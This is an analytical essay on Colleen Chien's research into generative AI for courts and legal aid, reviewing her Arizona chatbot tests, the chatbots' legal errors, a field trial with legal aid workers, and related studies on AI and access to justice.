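# Colleen V. Chien on Generative AI, Courts and the Access-to-Justice Gap

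## The argument for using generative AI in courts

Colleen V. Chien is a professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley, where she co-directs the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. Much of her research concerns patents and who benefits from innovation. She also founded the Paper Prisons Initiative, a research project on people who have a legal right to clear their criminal record but have not done so. More recently she has studied generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, and what it could do for people without a lawyer.

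Three of Chien's works deal with the argument for using generative AI in courts. In January 2024 she released *How LLMs Can Help Address the Access to Justice Gap* with Miriam Kim, a partner at the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, and Akhil Raj and Rohit Rathish, both graduates of Santa Clara University. LLMs are large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chien and Kim then ran a field trial with legal aid workers, who give free legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer, and reported it in *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025). A 2026 paper by Chien and other co-authors compares AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States.

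The Paper Prisons work explains much of Chien's approach. Chien estimated in 2020 that 20 to 30 million Americans qualified for expungement, the clearing or sealing of a criminal record, but had not received it. Chien and colleagues attribute much of this to procedure: people struggle to work out whether they are eligible, the paperwork is cumbersome, and lawyers cost money. For people who already qualify, the obstacle is often a form, which a chatbot might help them complete.

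### The justice gap

In the United States, people accused of a crime get a lawyer if they cannot afford one. The Legal Services Corporation (2022), which funds legal aid organizations, explains that people generally have no such right in civil cases, even when they risk losing their homes or families. It uses the term "justice gap" for the shortfall between the help low-income Americans need with civil legal problems and the help available to them.

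*The 2022 Justice Gap Study*, based on a survey of more than 5,000 adults, found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that had substantially affected them. The most common problems concerned consumer issues, health care, housing and income support. About 50 million Americans live in low-income households, which the study defined as those with incomes below 125% of the poverty threshold. In 2017, the Legal Services Corporation had put the share of problems with inadequate or no legal help at 86%, from a survey of 2,000 households, so there was no sign that the gap was closing before generative AI arrived.

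The 92% is a share of problems, not people. Chien and colleagues give it correctly in the body of their paper, but in the abstract they refer to an estimated 90% of low-income Americans who lack adequate help with civil legal problems. Chien and Kim repeat that wording in 2025. The survey does not support it. Only 74% of low-income households had any civil legal problem in the year before the survey, so it is hard to see how 90% of people could have gone without help for one. One household in five had ten or more problems, and these households will weigh heavily in any figure based on the number of problems.

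The Legal Services Corporation also found that low-income people bring about 1.9 million eligible problems a year to the legal aid offices it funds. The offices turn away 49% of these problems for lack of resources and fully resolve only 56% of the ones they take on. That leaves about 1.4 million problems a year, or 71%, with no help or too little.

But people seek legal help for only a quarter of the problems that substantially affect them. Software that makes legal aid lawyers faster could reduce the number of people their offices turn away. It does little for someone who never contacts a lawyer and may first deal with the legal system when a court summons arrives.

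### Why courts

The January 2024 paper starts from the observation that most low-income parties, who have no lawyer or too little of a lawyer's time, deal with the legal system mainly through the court itself. Chien and colleagues give the example of eviction, where landlords have a lawyer in 83% of cases and tenants in 4%. About 2.7 million households a year face the threat of eviction through the courts. The court's own website is an obvious place to put a tool meant to reach these tenants.

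Developers had built legal AI mainly for lawyers. The paper's example is Harvey, an invitation-only product for law firms. Its maker raised $80 million in December 2023. Courts had begun to use LLMs, but mostly internally. The clerk's office of the Superior Court in Maricopa County, Arizona, used ChatGPT and other tools for staff work but offered none of them to the public.

Courts publish many official forms, instructions and information sheets on the matters that bring self-represented litigants (people who take part in a case without a lawyer) to court. Arizona's self-help site covers fifteen such topics and California's sixteen. But the right page can be hard to find. A visitor may have to click through a series of topics, and older court chatbots work from fixed questions and answers, so they fail when a question is worded differently. Kim pointed out in Law360's *How Courts Can Use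 Generative AI To Help Pro Se Litigants* that an LLM lets people ask in their own words and still reach the right section of the website.

Language is a further barrier. About 9.5% of Arizona's population has limited English proficiency. The state supreme court's language plan mentions only Spanish, although Navajo and Chinese are also important languages there. An LLM can draft translations and explain legal terms as it translates.

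Chien and colleagues chose publicly available AI tools so that courts with little money could copy what they did. They built two chatbots without programming, by giving an existing AI system instructions and court documents. The chatbots were among five tests on Arizona court tasks. Despite some serious errors, the team found it encouraging that the work was so easy. Chief Justice John Roberts also saw promise in the technology, writing in his 2023 report on the federal courts: "For those who cannot afford a lawyer, AI can help."

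This argument requires only that AI be better than a web page that the person cannot find or cannot read, which is a much lower standard than being as good as a lawyer. But AI may fail to meet even that standard. A tenant who reads a clear, confident and wrong answer has no reason to call the clerk, as they might have done after finding nothing on the website.

### The recommendations

Chien and colleagues address four recommendations to courts and the people who work with them:

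- Start exploring now, although the tools are imperfect, because the need is large and the technology is improving.
- Give priority to uses where a legal expert can check the output, such as tools for court employees, legal aid lawyers and volunteers.
- Try chatbots for the public on form-based matters, for example uncontested divorces, small estates and name changes.
- Give developers feedback, so that they can build more reliable tools for courts and the people who use them.

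The case for starting early rests largely on the feedback courts can give developers. If courts wait for a reliable product, someone else has to build it, and developers who hear only from law firms will build for them. That is plausible, but developers also need a reason to act on what courts tell them, and the paper does not say who would pay. *How to Harness AI for Justice*, a *Judicature* article on the same question, is more cautious, describing early thinking about generative AI and access to justice as little more than "a tabletop exercise" and urging great care.

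There is some tension between expert checking and public chatbots, since no expert reads the answers a chatbot gives to the public. Choosing matters such as uncontested divorces, small estates and name changes eases this tension, because there is usually no opponent to exploit a mistake and the person can often correct a bad form and file it again.

One of the paper's suggestions fits this reasoning poorly. Chien and colleagues propose that courts also explore AI for "non-legal writing tasks", including the personal narrative in a restraining order application. But the California courts' instructions, which the paper cites, warn applicants that the judge will decide based on what they write there, so for a person seeking protection from a violent partner, that narrative may be the most important piece of legal writing in the case.

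### Wrong answers and legal advice

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact, such as an invented case or a wrong phone number. Lawyers who filed fabricated citations had made the problem notorious by 2023. Chien and colleagues worry more about self-represented litigants, who might get wrong information about their rights, court procedures or deadlines. They quote guidance for judges in England and Wales, which warns that people without lawyers "rarely have the skills independently to verify legal information" from chatbots. AI could also harm the courts by making it easy to submit frivolous or misleading filings. The paper also lists bias that a model picks up in training as a risk.

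Even a correct answer can raise a legal difficulty if it gives legal advice rather than legal information. Legal information explains the law or a procedure in general, while legal advice applies it to one person's situation. For example, "A tenant in Arizona has five days to appeal an eviction judgment" is information, while "You should appeal, because your landlord served the notice too late" is advice. US states mostly reserve advice to licensed lawyers, and anyone else who gives it risks a charge of unauthorized practice of law.

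Chien and colleagues expect a chatbot that relies on existing court forms to give legal information rather than legal advice. This is doubtful, because people want an LLM that responds to the details of their own case, and responding to those details turns information into advice. When Chien and colleagues asked their expungement chatbot whether a person caught at age 26 with two grams of marijuana was eligible, it answered that the person probably was and suggested consulting a lawyer. That answer comes very close to applying the law to one person's facts.

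The law review article *ChatGPT, Esq* describes legal technology companies as working in a "legal gray area" and argues for a narrower prohibition. Utah has instead set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised program in which companies may test legal services that the ordinary rules would forbid. In 2025, Chien and Kim recommended that others explore such sandboxes. They also suggested a voluntary "seal of approval" for legal aid chatbots of verified quality, which is a firmer safeguard than relying on court forms.

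### Would the gap narrow or widen?

The risk that AI might make the legal system more unequal is a "motivating concern" of the project, according to the 2024 paper. In *The Inequalities of Innovation* (2022), Chien had already examined who gains from new technology in the United States, where the top 1% of patentees took more than half of all new US patents in 2020 and women made up less than 13% of inventors. She separates inequality of income, of opportunity to innovate, and of access to the results. A single invention can worsen one of these and ease another, for instance by making its owner rich while reaching poor people as a cheaper product.

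Chien and colleagues also distinguish technologies by whom they help most. Technologies with a skilled bias are most helpful to people who already have skills, as a statistics program is to a statistician. Those with an unskilled bias are most helpful to people without them, as a phrasebook is to a traveler who does not speak the language. Chien and colleagues treat this bias as one of the main factors in whether a technology widens or narrows inequality.

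Generative AI could help people without legal training more than it helps lawyers, or the reverse. People without training should gain most from being able to ask legal questions in ordinary words, but judging whether the answers are right takes a good deal of training, which gives lawyers an advantage. The 2024 paper cannot settle which effect is larger, because its authors did the testing themselves and no litigants took part.

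In her blog post *In Praise of Inequality*, Chien calls innovation "a blessing whose unequal distribution just may be worth it", provided that it also leaves the worst-off better off. That is persuasive for a new drug, because a patient who gets it is no sicker for a richer patient having got it first. In a lawsuit, however, one side's gain is often the other's loss. Poggio (2024), in *AI Legal Tools Could Be Too Pricey For Those Most In Need*, reports a warning from the New York State Bar Association that landlords will probably use AI to bring more actions against tenants, who may not have the same tools to respond. Tenants could then write better answers than before and still lose their homes more often. This is a further reason to begin with name changes and uncontested divorces, where no opponent is using AI to win.

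The 2024 paper names four ways in which AI could widen the gap. One is a two-tier system, with human lawyers for the rich and inferior AI help for the poor. The law professor Drew Simshaw describes this risk in *Access to A.I. Justice* (2022). He argues that people in the lower tier would at best get something better than nothing, and at worst get harmful help that they lack the legal and technical knowledge to recognize. Lawyers must fit their service to the client's needs and face professional discipline if they fail to, but an app has no such duty. Simshaw adds that too much faith in the tools could lead people to abandon human legal aid.

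AI may also turn out to be very good but benefit well-funded firms most. Large firms can hire technical staff and buy products made for their needs, while small practices make do with cheaper tools. Slaw's *A Digital Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) makes the same complaint about Canada, where lawyers already had far better digital resources than people representing themselves. Poggio found that a subscription to the legal assistant CoCounsel cost $250 a month for one user in May 2024. One law school dean said that even $20 a month for a general chatbot could be a major expense for a legal aid organization.

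Chien and colleagues mention that a lack of technology literacy or language skills can keep people from using free tools. Vivian Wesson, who chaired the New York bar's task force on AI, told Poggio that the first obstacle is the price of a broadband connection.

The last of the four is political. Some reformers want a right to a lawyer in civil cases, and Chien and colleagues acknowledge that promoting AI may slow that effort. A legislature that believes chatbots have dealt with eviction has less reason to pay for tenants' lawyers.

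Simshaw also considers a future in which little changes, because legal technology has often disappointed and the profession is slow to adopt it. To avoid this, he proposes letting lawyers and technology companies work together more freely, including in sandboxes like Utah's. In a later essay, *Interoperable Legal AI for Access to Justice* (2025), he argues for more consistent technology and procedures so that AI can help more people.

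Chien gave her own reply in March 2024, in Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*. She wrote that AI could level the playing field, but only if "those on the bottom as well as on the top" get the tools and apply them. Two months later she told Poggio that legal aid risked being "underserved by AI". She accepts the danger and treats it as a reason to act early. She also wants evidence on what works. In her blog post she had argued for giving help to some people at random and comparing the results, and the field trial did this by randomly assigning extra support to some participants.

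Legal aid workers do not seem to have fallen behind since. *Access to Justice AI landscape*, a survey by the legal software company Everlaw, found that 74% of legal aid professionals said they used AI at work. An earlier Everlaw survey found that 37% of legal professionals were using generative AI. The questions differed, so the figures do not show that legal aid is ahead, but they ease the fear that it would be left out.

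Chien, however, was referring to legal aid lawyers when she spoke of those on the bottom. Their clients are poorer and have less training, and most people with a serious civil legal problem never become clients. A litigant who turns to a chatbot because no lawyer will take the case meets Chien's condition and is also in the lower tier that Simshaw describes. Whether the chatbot narrows the gap depends on what it is compared with. Chien and colleagues compare it with having no help, which is the usual situation today, and by that standard a reasonably accurate chatbot is a gain. Simshaw compares it with a lawyer, which is what the landlord has. The reply also does not address the right to a lawyer in civil cases. If AI reached every tenant and legal aid office in the country, a legislature could use that success as a reason not to pay for lawyers.

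## Tests of chatbots on Arizona court self-help tasks

In December 2023 Chien and colleagues tested chatbots on five tasks that an Arizona court might want done: translating a web page, finding free legal help, guiding people through clearing a marijuana record, answering questions from landlords and tenants, and suggesting improvements to court administrators. The team worked mainly with ChatGPT 4, which required a paid subscription. Where they could, they repeated the tasks with the free ChatGPT 3.5, Google's Bard and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. For the search for legal help they also tried Perplexity Pro, an AI search product. These models are now old, so the results don't show how often current chatbots make mistakes.

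The paper is a January 2024 draft marked as forthcoming in a law journal. Loyola of Los Angeles Law Review's *Volume 57, Number 4* (2025) contains the field trial by Chien and Kim but not the Arizona tests, so the results given here come from the draft. Its appendix prints the prompts and answers at length, so readers can check them against Arizona law. Chien and colleagues flag one error in the answers of their two legal chatbots, but a comparison with the statutes shows several more.

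### Translation

Courts that take federal money must make reasonable efforts to serve people with limited English. Some Arizona court pages already had a Google translation button. Its menu included Xhosa but not Navajo, and native speakers who reviewed the translations for the team found them unnatural.

The team took three sentences about types of legal representation from a court help site and asked each chatbot to translate them into Navajo and two other languages common in Arizona. ChatGPT 4 chose Spanish and Chinese. The team also asked the chatbots to write for readers with some high school education and explain any unfamiliar words. Native speakers judged the results. In Spanish, ChatGPT 4 scored 9, Bard scored 7.5, and ChatGPT 3.5 and the two Claude versions each scored 7, presumably out of ten.

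The hardest word to translate was "ghostwriting", which in American courts means that a lawyer prepares a document for someone who then goes to court without the lawyer. ChatGPT 3.5 translated it as "escritura fantasma", or writing by a ghost, and Bard and Claude 2 made much the same mistake. ChatGPT 4 used a phrase that means drafting to order, which one reviewer thought would still confuse a person who spoke only Spanish. None of the five Spanish versions explained the term, although the prompt had asked for an explanation. This matters more than a clumsy phrase elsewhere because ghostwriting is one of the cheaper ways to get a lawyer's help, and readers who don't recognize it will not ask for it.

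For Chinese, the reviewer preferred the free ChatGPT 3.5 to the paid version. Claude 2 produced no Chinese or Navajo and recommended a professional translator.

The main text lists the Navajo results as "unable to evaluate", but the appendix ranks ChatGPT 3.5 first, Bard second and the older Claude third. Chien and colleagues do not explain who made this ranking or why ChatGPT 4 is missing from it. The top-ranked translation also repeats the same few phrases over and over, unlike the English original. These problems make it hard to give the ranking any weight. The paper does not show that a Navajo speaker approved any of the translations, so a court that published one would be relying on text without evidence of such approval.

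### Finding legal help

The team next asked the chatbots for at least three public interest organizations that could help someone in Maricopa and Tempe with an immigration matter, along with phone numbers, email addresses, links and clinic times. They checked every number and link in the answers.

| Tool | Phone numbers given | Wrong numbers | Other faults the team marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 4 | 2 | None marked in the answer |
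| ChatGPT 3.5 | 2 | 1 | One link to the wrong page |
| Claude | 3 | 3 | All three links wrong, one wrong email address |
| Bard | 0 | 0 | One law firm listed as a public interest organization |
| Perplexity Pro | 0 | 0 | None |

Chien and colleagues named Bard the winner because it invented nothing. But neither Bard nor Perplexity Pro gave any phone numbers, so they could not give wrong ones, and a number to call is probably what the person most needs. Perplexity Pro's answer also included a statement that it could not browse the internet, which is odd for a search product.

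A court may not need generative AI to list the organizations that help with immigration in one county. The list is short, and a staff member can check it by calling the organizations. A chatbot could still help by directing people to that list, and Chien and colleagues recommend something similar.

### The expungement bot

The first of the team's two no-code chatbots dealt with Proposition 207, the 2020 measure that legalized recreational marijuana in Arizona and let people expunge some earlier marijuana offenses. The team used OpenAI's GPT builder, which takes instructions in ordinary sentences, to request a bot that would work out whether a user qualified, choose the right form and explain what to write in each field. They uploaded more than 50 pages of court forms and instructions, added very little else and tested the bot. Using the published version required a ChatGPT 4 subscription,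 a drawback for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

In the test with the 26-year-old caught with two grams, the bot first requested details, including the amount of marijuana and the date of the offense. The tester gave only the age and the amount. The bot then answered that the person was likely eligible because they met an age requirement of 21 and had far less than the 2.5-ounce limit.

The limit is right, but the law has no age requirement. The Arizona Legislature's *36-2862. Expungement; petition; appeal; dismissal of complaints; rules* defines eligibility by the offense and requires that the conduct took place before the section came into force. The age probably came from the rule on who may now use marijuana legally. While the team was building the bot, it had mentioned a separate petition form for juvenile court, which would be pointless if only people over 21 qualified. The bot also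 told the tester to make sure they had completed any sentence, which the law does not require. It gave its answer without having the date of the offense, which does affect eligibility.

The tester would have reached the right conclusion if the offense was old enough. Someone caught at 19 might read the same explanation and give up on a petition that the court must grant unless the prosecutor proves by clear and convincing evidence that the person is not eligible.

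The bot also understated the benefit of expungement, which matters to people deciding whether to apply. According to Chien and colleagues, it told users that expungement seals the record but does not erase the conviction. But the court must also vacate the conviction (cancel the judgment itself), and the person may then state that they were never arrested for or convicted of that offense. The order restores civil rights too, including the right to possess firearms, unless something else in the person's record prevents it.

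Chien and colleagues do not flag any of these errors. The age reasoning appears in both versions of the conversation they print, so it was not a one-time slip.

The test also bears on their claim that using existing forms keeps a bot to legal information rather than advice. The team had led the bot toward advice by asking it to decide whether a user qualified, and it told the tester which box on the petition was likely the right one for two grams. During construction, the bot had produced a disclaimer that it did not offer legal advice, but the disclaimer had no visible effect on its answers.

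AZ Court Help's *Instructions for Completing a Petition to Expunge Marijuana-Related Offense Records* lists the qualifying offenses, and readers check for themselves whether theirs is included. This is safer than telling each person whether they qualify. A chatbot could do the same in plainer words or another language, but people wouldn't get the personal answers they want.

### The eviction bot and the appeal deadline

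The second chatbot covered landlord-tenant disputes from both sides. The team gave it more than 100 pages of court notices, forms and information sheets. ChatGPT limited the number of attachments, so they had to combine documents and resize pages to keep text from being cut off. This was the greatest difficulty they report in building the chatbot.

Some of the answers were sensible. When a tester asked how many days a tenant has to respond to an eviction complaint, the bot directed the tenant to the court date on the summons instead of giving a number. It also warned that missing the date could lead to a default judgment, a ruling against someone who does not appear. The warning is useful because a tenant cannot appeal a default judgment, according to AZ Court Help, which supplied the passage for the translation test.

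The bot made its serious error when the tester asked how to challenge an eviction judgment. It answered that the notice of appeal was due "typically within 5 to 14 days", depending on the type of eviction. The deadline is five days, according to both the court's website and the statute, the Arizona Legislature's *12-1179. Appeal to superior court; notice; bond*. Under the statute, asking the court to set the judgment aside does not extend the time.

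The chatbot's answer of 14 days may have come from the rule for other lawsuits. An appeal packet from Mohave County Courts gives five days for evictions and 14 for other civil cases, and a chatbot could easily confuse the two. The team had uploaded all the information sheets from the court's eviction page and cites one of them for the five-day rule. The right answer was therefore very likely among the bot's documents, but uploading a document does not guarantee that a chatbot will follow it.

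Deadlines do vary with the type of eviction, but they are shorter for immediate evictions. According to the Mohave packet, a tenant in an immediate eviction who wants to stay during the appeal must file before the constable arrives, usually about 24 hours after the judgment.

Suppose a judge signs an ordinary eviction judgment on a Wednesday. Weekends count, so the tenant has until the following Monday to appeal. A tenant who believes the bot and files that Friday is four days late, and Maricopa County Justice Courts' *How to Appeal an Eviction Action Judgment* (2023) warns that the court cannot extend the time. By then, the landlord may also have returned to court for a writ of restitution, the order that lets them take back the home. Arizona Supreme Court's *Eviction Actions* explains that a landlord can do this after five days. The tenant could lose both the home and the chance to appeal.

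The bot corrected itself when the tester asked whether it was sure that a tenant could appeal more than five days after the judgment. It replied that the tenant typically had only five calendar days. But the question already contained the right number, so only someone who knew the deadline could have asked it. It is also unclear whether the bot found the rule in its documents or took the number from the question.

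Students in a class at Stanford Law School (2024) interviewed 43 adults, about half of them at a California family courthouse, and had them use a general chatbot to deal with a fictional eviction notice. The participants entered an average of 1.6 prompts. Their average trust in the tool, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose from 2.3 to 3.4 after they used it. Several people who said they did not trust it still seemed to accept specific facts, such as a number of days, without question.

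The study was small and used an imaginary problem. One result was more hopeful, since the most common next step participants chose was to call or write to someone. A lawyer or clerk would catch the mistake if the tenant called in time, but a tenant who relies on the wrong deadline may put off the call for too long.

### No running water

Chien and colleagues caught the deadline error. They did not comment on the bot's answer about a tenant who had been without running water for three weeks, though they print part of it in the main text as an illustration. Some of the answer is sound. The bot recommended written notice and good records, and it was right that the tenant could move to substitute housing and stop owing rent for that period.

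The rest is less reliable. The bot cited section 33-1364 of the Arizona statutes and told the tenant that they could have the water fixed and deduct the cost from the rent, up to $300 or half a month's rent, whichever was greater. But the rights given by the Arizona Legislature's *33-1364. Wrongful failure to supply heat, air conditioning, cooling, water* "do not include the right to repair". A tenant may obtain water another way and deduct the reasonable cost, which is different from hiring a plumber.

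The repair rule is in the preceding section, the Arizona Legislature's *33-1363. Self-help for minor defects*, and it has conditions that the bot left out. The tenant must give written notice and wait ten days, or less in an emergency. A licensed contractor must do the work. Before deducting anything, the tenant must give the landlord an itemized statement and a waiver of lien, a document in which the contractor gives up any claim on the property.

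The bot's most dangerous suggestion was that the tenant could withhold rent until the water came back and keep the money in a separate account. Section 33-1364 offers a choice of three remedies: obtaining the service and deducting its cost, claiming damages for the reduced value of the home, and moving to substitute housing. It gives no general right to stop paying rent while staying in the home. The bot repeated the claim, citing the same statute, in a letter for the tenant to send to the landlord. Sending the letter would reveal the mistake to the landlord, who would have an interest in using it.

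Arizona's own guidance is much more careful. AZ Court Help's *FAQ* advises tenants to seek legal advice before deducting costs and calls paying the rent and claiming the money later their "best option". In ABC15's *How to get your landlord to fix the heat*, Pamela Bridge of Community Legal Services says she often sees tenants who stop paying because they are angry with the landlord "and then they get evicted". Community Legal Services is also one of the organizations for which ChatGPT 4 gave a wrong phone number.

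These errors could compound. A tenant who withheld rent on the bot's suggestion could face an eviction case, lose it, and then ask the same bot how long they had to appeal.

### Planning for court administrators

In the last test, the team uploaded a summary of the first four and asked several chatbots how else AI could make courts more efficient. The answers were long and mostly generic, and nobody scored them. Claude 2's suggestions included automatic transcripts and headsets that would show subtitles during hearings. ChatGPT 4's included predicting how cases would end and looking for bias in jurors' "psychological and linguistic cues", both of which would raise serious questions of fairness. Bard's included personalized legal advice, which courts must avoid giving.

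The team also asked what equipment this would need, and Claude 2 recommended new servers for training AI systems and an overhaul of court databases. An administrator who took this advice at face value might conclude that AI was unaffordable, even though the team had just built two chatbots from a subscription and court forms.

### What a few prompts can show

The demonstrations are good evidence that a court can build a chatbot like this cheaply and without programmers. The appendix gives enough detail for court staff to repeat the steps with their own forms. Evidence that courts could do this was useful in January 2024, when they mostly kept such tools for internal use.

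These tests cannot establish an error rate, because the team chose the questions themselves, asked only a few, and usually printed one answer to each. Their questions were also clearer than many that a court would receive. One participant in the Stanford interviews, faced with the eviction notice, typed only "renters rights". The team also did not compare the bots with the court website, although the argument for the bots is that they are better than a page people cannot find or understand. To test that, a court could give some litigants the bot and others the website, then count how many in each group filed the right form on time. Counting how many kept their homes or cleared their records would be better still, but would take longer.

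The unflagged errors also weaken one of the paper's main safeguards, which is to begin with uses where a legal expert can check the output. Two of the four authors are lawyers. They chose and published these answers as examples of what the technology could do, but did not catch an age limit that does not exist and a right to withhold rent that the cited statute does not give. They meant the answers as illustrations and were not vetting them for a court. But the wrong statements read just like the right ones, and a reader can tell them apart only by checking the statute. A legal aid lawyer would have to do that for every answer, which uses up some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

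## A field trial with legal aid workers

Chien and Kim tested AI in the daily work of legal aid. Kim said on a Legal Talk Network podcast (2024) that the State Bar of California had been exploring legal technology for people without lawyers until funding and political disputes got in the way, and that it approached Berkeley's law school in the spring of 2023. California's rules on the unauthorized practice of law limit what developers can offer the public directly, so Chien and Kim gave the tools to legal aid workers, who have the training to catch mistakes.

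They first surveyed 202 legal aid professionals, then gave 91 people free use of paid AI tools for one to two months. The tools were GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT; CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers; and Gavel, which turns legal templates into fillable forms. Participants could also use the free versions of several other chatbots.

Some participants, chosen at random, also got "concierge" support, which consisted of examples from peers, office hours and individual help. Kim and a team of students were on call and answered emails. Chien said on the podcast that another training course would not help a lawyer who is about to meet a client and needs an answer on the spot.

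### Results

Chien and Kim found that by the end of the trial, 90% of participants reported higher productivity and 75% intended to keep using AI. Law360 adds that only a quarter reported a medium to high increase, so for most people the gain was small. Participants still worried about bias and hallucinations, and Chien told Law360 it was striking that they wanted to continue anyway.

Concierge support clearly raised the share of participants who reported positive effects from the tools, which was 88% with the support and 62% with standard access. The 90% figure must come from a different question, because an average for the whole group would have to fall between these two numbers.

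The survey also found that women were one-third as likely as men to be using AI already, and that half of women were unsure about using it or did not plan to, compared with 28% of men. Chien found this worrying because women make up about three-quarters of the legal aid workforce. If legal aid offices had waited for staff to start using AI on their own, most of them might not have done so. By the end of the trial, men's and women's outcomes were statistically indistinguishable.

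### How participants used the tools

Participants mostly used AI for tasks where a mistake would be easy to catch or would do little harm. They used it to summarize documents, do preliminary research, write first drafts, and translate between languages and from legal language into plain English. Chien's explanation is that legal aid lawyers have no time to double-check everything, so AI saves them time only where precision matters less.

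Chien and Kim published 100 of the participants' use cases with prompts and outputs. The head of the Innocence Center used CoCounsel to summarize trial records and appeal court opinions. At Legal Aid of North Carolina, a program director used Gavel to turn a template for a durable power of attorney, which lets one person act for another, into a form for volunteer lawyers. Another participant used GPT-4 to brainstorm discovery requests, demands for evidence that each side sends the other before trial. Participants also recorded how much time they saved and whether they would use the tool that way again. But Chien and Kim had asked for people's best examples, so the collection shows what can work but provides little evidence of how often it does.

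One site was a free weekly clinic at Glide Memorial Church in San Francisco, where many clients lack stable housing. Poggio (2024), in *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants*, describes a client facing eviction who brought in hundreds of pages of documents. The tools summarized them in minutes, and the client left with referrals and a plan. Bréyon Austin, who co-runs the clinic, said on the podcast that the lawyers ask each client for consent before using AI.

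A letter to a landlord is low-risk only if someone has checked any legal claim it makes. Kim said she does not worry about hallucinations when the task is a letter to settle a dispute, because it needs no legal citations and a non-lawyer could write it. That is true of many letters, but the Arizona eviction bot put its false claim about withholding rent in a letter of this kind.

### What the trial can show

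Everyone in the trial had the AI tools, so there was no similar group without them to show how much AI itself helped. Chien and Kim randomized only the support, which makes the comparison between 88% and 62% the part of the study that can show cause and effect.

The sample was small, however. If the two groups were about equal in size and everyone answered, the 95% confidence interval for the 26-point difference would run from about 9 to 43 points. Support probably helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. Participants also knew whether they were getting support, and people who have had weeks of personal help from a research team may answer that team's questions more favorably.

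The productivity figures are the participants' own estimates, and people can easily overlook the time they spent correcting a chatbot when they estimate how much time it saved them. The main findings also concern only the workers and don't include counts of clients served, homes kept or records cleared.

More productive lawyers do not necessarily serve more people. Austin said that the time saved at the Glide clinic went into longer conversations with each client, who then left feeling heard and respected. This is a benefit, but it does not reduce the number of people a legal aid office turns away. Chien and Kim seem to have become more careful on this point. They wrote in the March 2024 draft that the results suggested AI could "narrow the justice gap". The published abstract refers instead to enhancing "the provision of legal aid services".

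The gender result also needs care. If the trial had the same share of women as the profession, it included only about 23 men, so a difference of around 20 percentage points in how many men and women meant to continue could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The women who joined may also have been more open to AI than those who only answered the survey. The trial does show that many women found the tools useful once they had them, which is a good reason not to read low early use as a lack of interest, but it doesn't show that men and women benefited equally.

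### Other tests of AI in legal work

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) provide better evidence on speed in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, timed them and graded the work without knowing who had used AI. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Chien and Kim's participants used the same model, so they probably did save time, but it is much less clear whether their clients got better work.

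Public defenders in New Jersey had a worse experience with legal research. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies. Although they had given it relevant briefs, 66% of its answers had problems, such as not addressing nuances of the legal context. The test was exploratory and had no human answers for comparison, but its results are consistent with the trial, in which Chien and Kim's participants mostly avoided relying on AI for finished research.

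A tool made for one narrow task can do better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on an assistant that checks debt collection cases against legal requirements and cites the passages it relies on. In a randomized trial with 66 law students, those using the assistant were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. The team measured accuracy against the majority answer of three trained reviewers, which is much firmer evidence than users' own impressions.

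The Los Angeles tool could also help people who never contact a lawyer. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, and court attorneys have about four minutes to review each case. When the team audited 188 cases that the court had decided by default, 4% had defects serious enough that the court should not have entered judgment. Catching these defects would protect defendants who never responded. The trial used students, though, and busy court staff might not check the assistant's citations as carefully.

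The closest parallel to concierge support is a trial in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group got an AI assistant and training in using it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a third got only the general course. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the training, and comparing the last two shows the effect of access. Chien and Kim's design allowed only the first kind of comparison.

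Judges who received the targeted training used the assistant about four times as much as judges who had access to it without that training. Districts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. The training also shifted judges' use of the assistant away from open-ended legal questions and toward improving and summarizing text, similar to the choices Chien and Kim's participants made.

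This strongly supports Chien and Kim's view that how an organization introduces AI matters. The evidence includes court records as well as opinions, and the sample is far larger. The comparison is limited because clearing cases faster is good for a court but not always for a tenant or debtor, and a low appeal rate is weak evidence of quality where people cannot afford to appeal. The training was quite ordinary, consisting of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. If lectures work this well, legal aid organizations may not need people on call.

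The Everlaw survey adds little to this. It found that 74% of the legal aid organizations it covered use AI, but it had 112 respondents, according to Legal Talk Network's *Why Is Legal Aid Embracing AI Faster Than Other Legal Professionals* (2025), and Everlaw sells software to lawyers. The result suggests interest in AI but is not evidence that clients are better off.

### Getting better tools to legal aid

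Chien and Kim's first proposal is that AI companies make their products free for legal aid. This has partly happened, as Law360's *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap* reports that several companies offer legal aid free or discounted licenses, some with product support. Austin had named cost as a major concern for both legal aid organizations and people representing themselves, who don't benefit from a license for lawyers.

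They also want a national help desk offering concierge support to legal aid workers. The nearest thing so far may be a series of hour-long training sessions scheduled for July 2026 by Everlaw, OpenAI and LSNTAP, a technology assistance project for legal aid. These sessions resemble the Pakistani lectures more than the on-call help that Chien and Kim tested. Chien also suggested that lawyers whose firms pay for good tools could teach the legal aid groups they volunteer with, as Kim had done at the Glide clinic. That costs little, but it helps most in cities with large law firms.

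Chien and Kim expect more from tools that legal aid lawyers design for the public to use. On the podcast, Chien said there would still be "a huge gap" even if every legal aid lawyer were twice as productive. A lawyer helps clients one at a time, and many people don't know that free help exists or can't easily get it. Software can serve many people at once, at any hour, and legal aid lawyers know which problems are most common and where people get stuck.

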